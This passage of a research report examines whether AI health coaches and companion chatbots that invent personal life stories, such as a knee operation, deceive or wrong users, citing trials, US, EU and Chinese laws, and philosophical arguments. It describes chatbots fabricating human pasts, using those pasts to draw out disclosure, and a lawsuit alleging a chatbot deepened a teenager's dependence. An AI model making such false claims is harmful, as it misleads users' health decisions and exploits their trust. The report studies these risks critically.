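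They also think reminders could do harm. People often confide in a chatbot because it won't judge them or tell their classmates, and confiding tends to increase attachment, so emphasising that it isn't human might strengthen the bond. A reminder might also sadden someone who has nobody else to talk to. Interviewed in *Ask the expert* (Higley, 2026), Campos-Castillo calls for research into wording that would limit dependence without causing distress.

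The argument about confiding is the less convincing of the two. If reminders don't work because users already know the facts, it isn't obvious why the same reminders would make them confide more. The available experiments suggest the opposite, since people wrote less to a partner they had been told was an AI. But those experiments compared an AI label with a claim to be human, so the results may not apply to someone who has used a companion for a year.

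Reminders that a companion is a program could sadden even users who already know it. A widower, for example, may not want to hear it at two in the morning. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo warn that in extreme cases a reminder might contribute to suicidal thoughts, and mention a young person whose final message expressed a wish to join a chatbot in its reality. We can't tell from one message what effect a reminder would have had, but it is a good reason to study when reminders should pause, as Laestadius suggests. No trial of repeated reminders appears to have settled that question by late 2026.

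### Stories that happened to somebody

A coach can share real people's stories instead of inventing them. In a 2014 pilot, Manuvinakurike and colleagues took weight-loss stories from the internet and used an algorithm to choose the ones most likely to help each reader. Readers' confidence that they could lose weight rose more with these stories than with stories chosen at random.

Researchers at Delft University of Technology got a less encouraging result with Jody, a virtual coach that helps people set a running or walking goal. They asked 72 people, aged 20 to 74, to introduce themselves and describe a goal they had reached in the past year. One had walked every day for a month regardless of the weather. The researchers removed identifying details and had 36 other people rate how motivating the accounts were. They used the ratings to build a statistical model to predict which accounts would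 motivate a given user. Of the personal characteristics in the model, the strongest predictor was how similar the user's level of physical activity was to that of the person who gave the account.

In March 2022, 39 people used Jody for about seven minutes each. Jody asked for a rough goal, showed the user two accounts, and helped the user make the goal more specific, check that it was attainable and set a deadline. Nineteen people saw accounts the model had picked for them. The other 20 saw two of the three accounts the raters had found most motivating overall.

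| Outcome | Average | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|
| Change in self-efficacy (0 to 100) | −12.4 | −20.4 to −4.2 |
| Further change with matched accounts | −3.6 | −21.0 to 13.5 |
| Extra motivation from matched accounts (scale from −3 to 3) | +0.31 | −0.09 to 0.72 |
| Attitude to Jody (−3 to 3) | 1.54 | 1.19 to 1.90 |

People liked Jody, but their self-efficacy, meaning their confidence that they could run or walk as much as they intended, fell by about half a standard deviation. The researchers had expected it to rise, and they put the probability of a true rise at 0.002. Matched accounts were probably a little more motivating than generic ones (a probability of 0.93), but they had no detectable effect on self-efficacy.

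The researchers suspect that users had overestimated themselves and became more realistic once they thought the goal through. This is plausible, because Jody made them consider whether they could reach it and by when. If they are right, the stories had little to do with the fall in confidence. The trial can't separate the effect of the stories from that of the goal-setting, since everyone both read accounts and worked on a goal. Lower confidence isn't necessarily bad for someone who swaps a ten-kilometre run for a three-kilometre one and then does it. The researchers didn't measure how much anyone exercised afterwards.

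True accounts can mislead too. Jody's accounts all came from people who had succeeded, because the researchers had asked each person for a goal they had reached. If 100 people try to walk every day for a month and ten manage it, a coach that tells only those ten stories makes success look far more common than it is. The coach could avoid this by also saying how many people tried. Another risk is that the more closely an account matches the user's own life, the easier it may be to guess whose account it is.

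A coach that tells a real person's story also has to tell it about someone other than itself. In the 2009 trial, people talked to the counsellor less when it told its stories about a friend, although they walked more. The friend was fictional, so the trial didn't test how people respond to stories about a real person, but a developer who switches to real accounts may see fewer conversations.

Users can also supply the stories themselves. *Remini* (2025) describes a chatbot that helps people who are close to each other reminisce together. Because they talk about their own shared past, the chatbot doesn't need an invented one. The paper suggests that this focus on the human partners reduces the risk of attachment to the chatbot, though some participants still wanted it to act more human and others were uncomfortable treating it as a humanlike partner. A health coach could similarly ask a smoker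 how she got through her longest spell without cigarettes, then remind her of her answer when she is about to give in.

### Coaches that talk as machines

Laura's jokes about having no legs show that a coach can talk about itself without claiming a human past. It is uncertain how much rapport a coach loses this way, because the results for the machine version of Arnold and Arron were mixed and the trial of the space-traveller robot had no human version for comparison.

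A larger experiment suggests that a human identity matters less than an expressive manner. *Exploring the Effects of Chatbot Anthropomorphism and Human Empathy* (2025) measured how much people empathised with a chatbot. Cognitive empathy, which is understanding another's state of mind, averaged 3.39 when the chatbot had a human identity and 3.15 when it didn't (p = .042). With strong emotional expression it averaged 3.58, compared with 2.96 for weak expression (p < .001). In standard deviations, the differences are

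identity: (3.39 − 3.15) ÷ 1.00 ≈ 0.24

emotional expression: (3.58 − 2.96) ÷ 0.96 ≈ 0.65

Based on these figures, a developer could drop the chatbot's human identity and lose fairly little. But empathy for a chatbot is different from rapport with it, and people may well understand a coach's supposed feelings without trusting its advice. Keeping the emotional expression also leaves part of the problem, because a program that tells a user it is heartbroken for her is still making something up.

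In the American part of *CompanionSim* (n = 628), frequent statements about being an AI lowered ratings of a simulated chatbot's likability and of "cognitive trust", which is close to what this report calls performance trust. Invented claims about personal relationships also lowered cognitive trust, along with affective trust, the more emotional kind. Claims about a relationship with the user lowered both kinds of trust, likability and humanlikeness.

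These ratings came from people judging simulated conversations, and a disclaimer may annoy an onlooker more than someone who wants to know what they're dealing with. The wording probably matters too. Laura's remark that it can't use the athletic centre without legs conveys much the same fact as "As an AI, I do not have a body", but sounds less like a legal notice.

A machine coach can also tell true stories in the first person if it keeps good records of earlier sessions. After a month it might say, "I've asked you about walking on 20 mornings, and the rainy ones were the hardest for you." This describes a real history that no other coach shares with the user, though it is far less reassuring than hearing from a fellow patient.

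### Legal duties in December 2026

California's companion chatbot law, *Senate Bill No. 243* (California Legislature, 2025), took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. It covers AI systems that give adaptive, humanlike responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship across several conversations. It exempts customer service bots, some video game characters and simple voice assistants, but has no exemption for health coaches.

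A chatbot operator in California must clearly disclose that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person would otherwise take it for a human. If the operator knows a user is a minor, it must always disclose that the user is talking to an AI. By default, it must also remind the minor at least every three hours that the chatbot isn't human and that they should take a break. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for $1,000 per violation or their actual losses, whichever is greater. In September 2026 the state added requirements that operators assess chatbots' risks to children and submit to independent audits (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*).

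New York's companion law has applied since 5 November 2025 and protects adults and children alike. New York State's *Section 1700* (2025) defines an AI companion as a system designed to simulate a sustained humanlike relationship by doing three things:

- remembering earlier sessions and the user's preferences
- asking emotional questions that the user didn't prompt
- keeping up a dialogue about personal matters

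This definition would exclude a coach that only records steps and answers questions about stretching, but it would probably include one that remembers a user's divorce and asks, unprompted, how he is coping.

*N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025) requires a notice that the user isn't communicating with a human. The law requires it at the start of an interaction, though no more than once a day, and at least every three hours during a continuing interaction. Someone who talks to a coach for five minutes every morning would therefore see 30 notices in a 30-day month, while someone who talks to a companion for four hours in one evening would see two.

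New York's newer law for minors, the State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), goes well beyond labels. It bars operators from providing minors with 12 kinds of "unsafe" feature, including any output suggesting that the AI is a real or fictional character "that is human, alive, or experiences human emotions". The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $25,000 per violation. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the law on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, as LaCasse notes in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*.

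In the European Union, Article 50 of the AI Act requires providers to make sure people know they are interacting with an AI system, unless this is obvious from the context. As passed in 2024, the Act set this duty to begin on 2 August 2026. Krook (2025), in *Manipulation and the AI Act*, argues that such transparency rules don't stop people from forming close attachments to chatbots, and that labels may even deepen their trust. The Act also bans some manipulative and deceptive AI practices that cause significant harm. Krook thinks this ban can cover harm that builds up over time, but doubts it will prevent the effects of long conversations in which each exchange seems harmless.

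China's internet regulator published draft rules for humanlike AI services in December 2025. The draft required providers to tell users prominently that they were dealing with an AI and to prompt them to take a break after two hours of continuous use. It also prohibited using misleading information to lead users into unreasonable decisions.

### A labelled coach with a knee operation

An LLM coach that is clearly and accurately labeled as an AI could still tell a user who is nervous about surgery a false story: "When I had my knee operation, I was walking again within a week."

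| Rule | What it requires of the label | Does it prohibit the story? |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 | A notice if a reasonable person would take the coach for a human; always for known minors | No |
| New York, Section 1702 | A notice at the start, at most once a day, and every three hours | No |
| New York, law for minors | A label doesn't make the story lawful | Yes, from January 2027, unless an age check shows that the user is an adult |
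| EU, Article 50 | Information that the user is dealing with an AI, unless obvious | No |
| China, 2025 draft | A prominent notice | Only if it misleads the user into an unreasonable decision |

In California, a mention of knee surgery could indirectly trigger the duty to give a notice by helping to convince a reasonable person that the coach is human. Once the notice is clear enough to correct that impression, the operator has met the duty and the coach can keep telling the story. New York's rule on adults also allows the story to continue, but requires the notice whatever the coach says.

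The New York law for minors covers the story because a knee operation suggests that the coach has a human body. Presenting the coach openly as a fictional patient wouldn't help, since the ban includes fictional characters. An LLM version of the robot from another planet might also break the law, because a space traveller is presumably alive. The operator also has to check users' ages, so it can't let the coach tell the story to everyone who hasn't mentioned being at school.

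That law allows some of the truthful alternatives but restricts others. A coach could tell a 16-year-old about a real patient who walked within a week, because this doesn't suggest that the coach is human. It could also say that it has no knees. But the law prohibits using what a minor said about their health in an earlier session, or more than 12 hours ago, so the coach couldn't choose a patient's story based on last week's conversation or recall what the user said over a month of rainy mornings. The law also prohibits outputs that imply a professional relationship with the user, which may make it difficult to offer minors anything that calls itself a coach.

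For adults, more general laws might still apply to the story. The EU's ban on harmful manipulation could be relevant if the story persuaded someone to try walking too soon and they were badly hurt, though a regulator would have to connect the injury to a prohibited practice. Levy reports that eight US states sued OpenAI in October 2026 under their consumer protection laws, accusing it of deceiving adults, among other things. A state could try a similar argument against a coach whose invented recovery helped sell subscriptions. The coach's operator would no doubt point to the label. A court would then have to decide whether a customer who knows that the coach is an AI could still reasonably believe that a real person had the operation.

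## Whether an invented life story deceives or wrongs the user

Whether the coach's invented knee operation wrongs the user is a separate question from whether it is lawful. Four further questions about the story can also have different answers: whether it is false, whether the user believes it, whether anyone intends the user to believe it, and whether it can wrong a user who doesn't believe it.

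The knee story is false whatever one thinks about machine minds, because the program never had surgery. "I enjoyed our talk" is harder to call simply true or false, because philosophers disagree about whether a program could enjoy a conversation.

Belief is harder to assess because people can believe part of a story. A man who knows that the coach is a program won't think it had an operation, but he may still conclude from its story that people usually walk again within a week, and book his time off work accordingly. Telling him that the coach is an AI doesn't correct that belief, because he already knew it was a program.

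Developers' intentions also vary. A developer who writes the story by hand may want users to believe it or only to enjoy it. The Northeastern researchers seem to have wanted users only to enjoy it, since they worried about seeming dishonest. When an LLM improvises a story, nobody has chosen the words. But a developer who reads the transcripts, sees that the coach keeps inventing operations and leaves it running has chosen to let users hear these stories.

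### The defence from fiction

People greet robots and even drink toasts with them while knowing they are machines. Clark and Fischer (2023), in *Social robots as depictions of social agents*, explain this by comparing robots with statues, puppets and plays. A visitor to Florence can see the same object as a block of marble, a statue, and David preparing to fight Goliath. Similarly, a person can see a robot as machinery, a depiction, and the character it depicts.

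People engage with a character while knowing it is a depiction. The audience at *Hamlet* is horrified when Hamlet stabs Polonius, but nobody calls an ambulance for the actor. The same happens in conversation. On television in 1964, Candice Bergen happily accepted an invitation to go dancing from Charlie McCarthy, a ventriloquist's dummy that she knew her father was operating.

On this view, a coach's childhood belongs to a character, as Hamlet's dead father does, and describing it is no more a lie than an actor's lines are. Clark and Fischer make a claim about psychology, but Aylett et al. use it as the basis for an ethical defence. They argue that deception can be acceptable when the context permits it, as in fiction, and that trust questionnaires don't account for people's willing suspension of disbelief. Readers trust a historical novelist to be consistent and entertaining without expecting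 every conversation in the book to have happened.

Strong feelings towards a character don't refute this defence. Some critics have argued that people's real emotions show that they treat robots as real social agents. Clark and Fischer (2023), in *On depicting social agents*, reply that pretence often produces real emotions. In one experiment they cite, about a fifth of 150 women cried at a five-minute clip from the film *Steel Magnolias*. A user's affection for a coach therefore doesn't show whether the coach has fooled her.

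The evidence that people see robots as depictions can also be interpreted in other ways. In one study that Clark and Fischer discuss, 90 children and teenagers spent 15 minutes with a humanoid robot called Robovie. Afterwards, 60 per cent said it had feelings and 89 per cent said a person could sell it. Clark and Fischer suggest that the feelings belong to the character, while the machine is what can be sold. But people also sell dogs, which have feelings, so some participants may have thought of Robovie as a similar kind of creature. When asked whether it was a living being, 38 per cent wouldn't say yes or no.

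Asking people whether they are pretending may not show whether they are. Rueben (2023), in *Meta-cognition about social robots could be difficult*, warns that people's reports of how they think about robots may be incomplete or inaccurate. A better test of a coach's stories might be to ask listeners about a decision the stories could influence, such as how much time they would take off work after a knee operation.

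People also differ in how willing they are to play along. In the Robovie study, 97 per cent of people returned the robot's greeting, but only 78 per cent did so with a robot in a Danish concert hall, and 40 per cent with a robotic wheelchair in a laboratory. Someone who won't play along with a coach's life story hears only a machine producing false sentences. The story probably doesn't deceive him, but he has no reason to want it.

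### How a coaching session differs from a play

A theatre audience knows it is watching a performance because it has bought tickets and can see the stage. Aylett et al. accept that such context is crucial, and point out that acting in a play is different from pretending to be someone's close friend at a real social gathering. A coaching session is more like the gathering. "I rested my knee for two days" is part of the coach's invented character, while "You should rest your knee for two days" is advice that the developer means the user to follow. The user hears both in the same voice, perhaps in the same minute.

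Clark and Fischer note that people routinely work out which features of a depiction matter. Visitors to a statue know that its shape represents a man and that the pigeon droppings aren't part of the depiction. Clark and Fischer also note that a depicted character can do real things, as when a robot kicks a ball to someone. A coach's advice is real in the same way. But it is much harder for a user to tell whether a recovery time the coach mentions is fictional or factual than for a visitor to tell droppings from marble.

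In Clark and Fischer's account, people immersed in a good story don't keep stopping to reflect, and it takes something like an actor forgetting a line to interrupt their immersion. Playwrights want this effect, but a patient absorbed in a coach's story of recovery may not pause to decide which details to discard.

Clark and Fischer also hold that people interpret a depiction by working out what its maker intended. Visitors see the statue as David because they think Michelangelo meant them to. Likewise, a user can treat a coach's past as fiction only if she can tell that the developer meant it as fiction. The principle that stories should be believable makes this harder to tell. A developer who makes the knee story as plausible as possible, and gives no sign that it is invented, can't fairly claim that the user understood it as fiction. An LLM's improvised story is an even harder case, because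 no author had any intention about that particular story.

Users who know that a cartoon character has no body may still be deceived by its life story, because they may think a person is controlling it. Clark and Fischer observe that people sometimes suspect a robot has a hidden human operator, and that they are often right, because researchers use hidden operators in many experiments.

The defence that these stories are fiction is therefore strongest when a coach introduces "today's episode" of an invented life and keeps medical facts out of the plot, and weak when the coach mentions its own invented operation in the middle of discussing the user's real one.

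### Fisk's objection and the soft toy

Aylett et al. quote a warning against robot companions that Malcolm Fisk gave when speaking about the care of older people. He argues that robots can only imitate feelings, so any companionship a person imagines with one can "only be founded on deception".

This conclusion also assumes that people can feel accompanied only if they believe the robot has feelings. Aylett et al. dispute this with the example of a soft toy. Adults don't think they are deceiving a child by giving her a toy bear, even though she talks to it and pretends it is a social being. People can believe and not believe at the same time, and this ability helps them enjoy company, rehearse conflicts and try out ideas.

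The example is a good reply to Fisk's claim about *all* companionship with machines, but it doesn't justify invented life stories. The child makes up what the bear says and can change it whenever she likes, whereas a developer or a model writes the coach's lines. According to Clark and Fischer, children don't distinguish fictional worlds as adults do until they are seven or older. Adults still accept the game because very little depends on a mistake. But most parents would object to a talking bear that said its tummy ache went away when it stopped taking its medicine.

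Fisk's worry also covers a harm that the comparison with a soft toy leaves out. A relative who hears that Grandmother has a companion may visit her less often. That would be a loss to her even if she knew what the robot was and it never claimed to have had a childhood.

### Users who help to deceive themselves

A user can also start out knowing that a coach is a program and gradually lose sight of it. Narwane, Gunawan and Kollnig (2026), in *Exploring the "Banality" of Deception in Generative AI*, discuss this as "banal deception", the media scholar Simone Natale's term for deception built into the everyday working of a technology. A chatbot's influence builds up over many ordinary exchanges, whereas a website that hides its cancel button tricks people at one identifiable moment. Users contribute to the chatbot's influence by filling the gaps with what they expect from human conversation.

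For example, a user might politely ask a coach about its weekend. The coach invents a walk by the sea, the user says it sounds lovely, and she asks again the following Monday. She has now helped to create the coach's invented past, though she never decided to take part in a fiction.

A user who believes an agent's invented life story looks the same from the outside as one who is willingly suspending disbelief, but only the second would still separate the invention from the facts when something depended on it. Aylett et al. expect that people may shift between pretending and believing over time, so a developer who checks users' understanding only when they sign up could miss the change.

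Narwane and colleagues suggest that if users contribute to the deception, they may also be able to stop, with the help of education and tools that interrupt an overly smooth conversation. They also want regulators to audit conversations over time instead of judging single screenshots. They offer these views for discussion and don't test how often people contribute to their own deception.

Narwane and colleagues admit that calling users complicit may seem harsh. A more serious difficulty is that people can take part in a deception without consenting to it, as victims of romance scams do. The two sides are also unequal, because a company can compare thousands of conversations to find out what keeps people talking, while the user is only being polite. Narwane and colleagues recognise that children are less able to protect themselves. They discuss a lawsuit against OpenAI by the parents of a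 teenager who died by suicide. The parents allege that ChatGPT became his main source of companionship and reinforced his dependence.

### The argument from benefit

Some people would accept a deception that did the user enough good. They would argue that an exercise coach's invented stories keep people talking to it, that talking to it makes them healthier, and that better health matters more than a harmless falsehood.

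Aylett et al. cite the Northeastern work as evidence that make-believe can greatly improve how well a system serves a specific goal. But the improvement was in conversation, and people walked less with the first-person stories. The difference in walking is only weak evidence of harm, but anyone who defends a falsehood by its benefits needs evidence of a benefit.

The argument is stronger for companion agents, because their purpose is to comfort. It may also apply to RecoveryTeller, the chatbot that claims to have recovered from an eating disorder, since people felt more supported by it than by a chatbot that claimed no such past. But comfort that rests on a false belief may not last once people learn the truth. Goel and colleagues cite research in which people found artificial empathy convincing until they learned where it came from. The invented story should also be compared with a warm,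 truthful coach rather than a cold one. If the truthful coach would comfort people almost as well, the invention adds only a small benefit to weigh against its risks.

Aylett et al. say that a deception matters even if it achieves a positive outcome.

### Borrowed credibility

A story about illness can also make advice seem better supported than it is. In one type of caregiver story that Goel and colleagues describe, a pill organiser helped a family keep track of whether someone had taken a dose. Caregivers give weight to such stories because they come from people who have faced the same problem.

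A made-up example shows how much weight is at stake. Suppose a woman thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that an organiser would help her father. She also thinks that a caregiver in her position would be likely to report success if organisers help people like him (a probability of 0.8), and less likely if they don't (0.3). After reading one honest report, she should revise her estimate as follows:

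odds before = 0.40 ÷ 0.60 ≈ 0.67

odds after = 0.67 × (0.8 ÷ 0.3) ≈ 1.78

probability after = 1.78 ÷ 2.78 ≈ 64 per cent

Now suppose a chatbot would produce the same story whether or not organisers help. Both probabilities are then equal, so the odds don't change and her estimate should stay at 40 per cent. If she raises it to 64 per cent anyway, she is giving the story 24 points of credibility that it doesn't warrant.

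The chatbot's suggestion may still deserve some weight because the model has learned from many people's writing, but the invented family adds none. The woman can mistake the story for evidence even if she knows the chatbot isn't human, as long as she assumes the story came from a real household.

A story can also comfort people because they believe it happened. Goel and colleagues give the example of a caregiver who felt guilty about moving a relative into memory care and later saw that needing help wasn't a failure. This reassures the reader because someone who loved their relative made the same choice and came to terms with it. When a chatbot tells the story as its own, no such person exists. A novel could console the reader with a similar story, but the reader would know it was a novelist's view of life.

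The woman relied on an invented story as evidence when she made a decision about her father's care. A developer might say that this did no damage because pill organisers are harmless, but the outcome depends on the advice, and the same kind of story could support stopping a drug. Goel and colleagues recommend that chatbots use real caregivers' accounts with a clear source, and direct people to human peers when they need lived experience.

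### Intimacy with only one party at risk

A user who tells an AI coach about her drinking gives it information that could embarrass her or reach her employer, while the coach risks nothing by telling her about an invented divorce.

This imbalance doesn't wrong the user by itself. Goel and colleagues note that caregivers may value an AI because it doesn't judge them or expect anything in return. A good therapist, too, may listen for years without confiding in the client. The imbalance becomes a problem when an invented personal story makes the exchange look mutual. In Lee's study, some students felt they owed the chatbot a serious answer after it had confided in them. A user who feels this way about an invented story doesn't owe anyone an answer.

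She could feel this even if she didn't believe the story, because people often respond to a story that is told like a confidence. This seems the clearest way an invented past could wrong someone without deceiving her: a developer uses her sense of fairness to get information she would otherwise have kept to herself. Viewers of *Steel Magnolias* also feel real emotion about a story they know is fiction, but watching it doesn't lead them to disclose personal information, such as how much they drink, to the people who made it.

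How serious the wrong is depends partly on who benefits from the answer. Clark and Fischer compare social robots to employees, such as a bakery server, who act on someone else's authority. Customers can see whom the server works for, but a robot's controls are hidden and the people responsible are harder to identify. Aylett et al. are particularly suspicious of companion products. They argue that the business model encourages dependence and lets companies make money from users' data without taking direct responsibility for the system.

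A profit motive doesn't make a story deceptive, since theatres charge for stories too. But unlike theatregoers, a health coach's customers are paying to get fitter. A company that charged a subscription could profit from stories that kept users talking, even if the stories didn't get them to walk more.

### Consent, and the case of AMPER

A healthy adult could settle many of these problems in advance. A coach might ask, "Would you like me to tell you invented stories? I won't use them to support medical advice." Someone who says yes knows the stories are fiction, as a theatregoer does, and can change her mind later. Accepting an app's general terms isn't the same as agreeing to the stories, because the terms may never mention them.

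Advance consent is less reliable when a person is in distress. A woman might enjoy her coach's fictional life in an ordinary week and agree to hear more of it. After a relapse, she may want proof that someone has survived what she is going through. If the coach then says "I got through it", she may take that as a reason for hope, even though she had agreed to the fiction. A person with dementia may agree to a fiction and later forget that it is one.

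The AMPER project, at Heriot-Watt and Strathclyde universities in Scotland, has faced this problem in developing an app in which an animated character helps people with Alzheimer's disease reminisce with a carer. Aylett et al., who belong to the team, decided not to give the character a backstory or make companionship one of its aims. They say this avoids many of the serious problems that such characters raise for vulnerable users. They also decided not to use the character to encourage people to disclose sensitive information, though they accepted that some would do so anyway.

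The character still has plenty to talk about. Wilson, Lim and colleagues (2024), in *Demonstration of the AMPER System for Individuals with Alzheimer's Disease*, describe an app that draws on a BBC archive of pictures, sound and video. It favours the years when the user was between 15 and 30, which older people tend to remember well. In each session, the app offers up to three collections of three items, and the character describes each item and asks a question about it. For a 1970s picture of a comedian on a talk show, it asks whether the user has any favourite comedy performances. The user and the carer then talk to each other.

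In AMPER, the memories come from the archive and the two people in the room. An LLM writes the descriptions and questions in advance, and a person checks them before the character speaks them. This matters as much as the decision about backstories, because an unsupervised LLM might invent a town if a user asked where it grew up. A woman with dementia might then worry about the LLM's mother, or ask after her every week.

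Some make-believe remains, because the character has a human appearance and voice and the app orders its material in a way that imitates human memory. The 2023 plan also included giving users positive feedback to build their confidence, although praise from a program may suggest that somebody was moved by what they said. Aylett et al. acknowledge that they are still using a fiction and need to monitor its effect on users and their trust. They distinguish it from deception about the app itself, because the project explains its purpose to users and carers, who also help design it.

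A character can borrow credibility even without a backstory. The project's advisers suggested that the character might look like a trusted real person, such as the broadcaster David Attenborough. A user might then trust a description because of that person's unrelated career. The version that Wilson and colleagues describe offers a choice of four characters, two male and two female.

In its announcement *Storytelling AI set to improve wellbeing of people with dementia*, the Edinburgh innovation programme DDI called AMPER's planned system an "AI companion" that would boost confidence and combat depression. Clark and Fischer give "Here is your companion" as an example of telling people how to interpret a robot when introducing it. A family that read the announcement could therefore expect the kind of relationship that AMPER's researchers had chosen not to offer.

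The project has also published little about what users with dementia believe about its characters. In *Co-creation design of virtual agents for reminiscence therapy in dementia care*, Parra, Lim and colleagues (2025) report that people aged 59 to 87 without cognitive impairment gave eight shortlisted characters an average of 87.6 out of 130 for trustworthiness. These ratings can help in choosing a pleasant character, but they don't show whether someone with Alzheimer's disease would take it for a person. Wilson and colleagues planned a randomised trial with 40 people from the intended group, and could use it to study that question as well as the effect on reminiscence.

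### What each position permits

The positions differ in what they allow for three kinds of user. Fisk and the researchers who hold the other views didn't address all of these cases, so some entries extend their reasoning.

| Position | Healthy adult | Patient in distress | Person with dementia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence from fiction | Stories that the coach marks as fiction and keeps apart from advice | The same, while the patient can still tell them apart | Only stories that the person recognises as pretence each time |
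| Fisk's objection | A coach that works as a tool, but no promise of companionship | The same, with no imitation of a caring relationship | No machine promoted as a companion or substitute carer |
| Banal deception | Stories, with interruptions that help the user keep the facts in mind | Stories only if someone watches for growing dependence | Very little, because the safeguards rely on the user noticing |
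| Argument from benefit | Stories that improve health more than a truthful coach does | Stories that bring lasting relief without delaying treatment | Stories that comfort the person without causing confusion or worry |
| Borrowed credibility | Stories that lend no support to medical advice | No claim to have survived the patient's illness | Real people's stories, with a carer who knows the source |

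A developer can't always tell how vulnerable a user is. Someone who signs up as a healthy adult may later be diagnosed with cancer, and an older user's memory may fail so gradually that nobody updates the settings. A coach that can't detect such changes would need to apply the rules for its more vulnerable users to everyone, or at least stop telling invented stories as soon as the conversation turns to illness.
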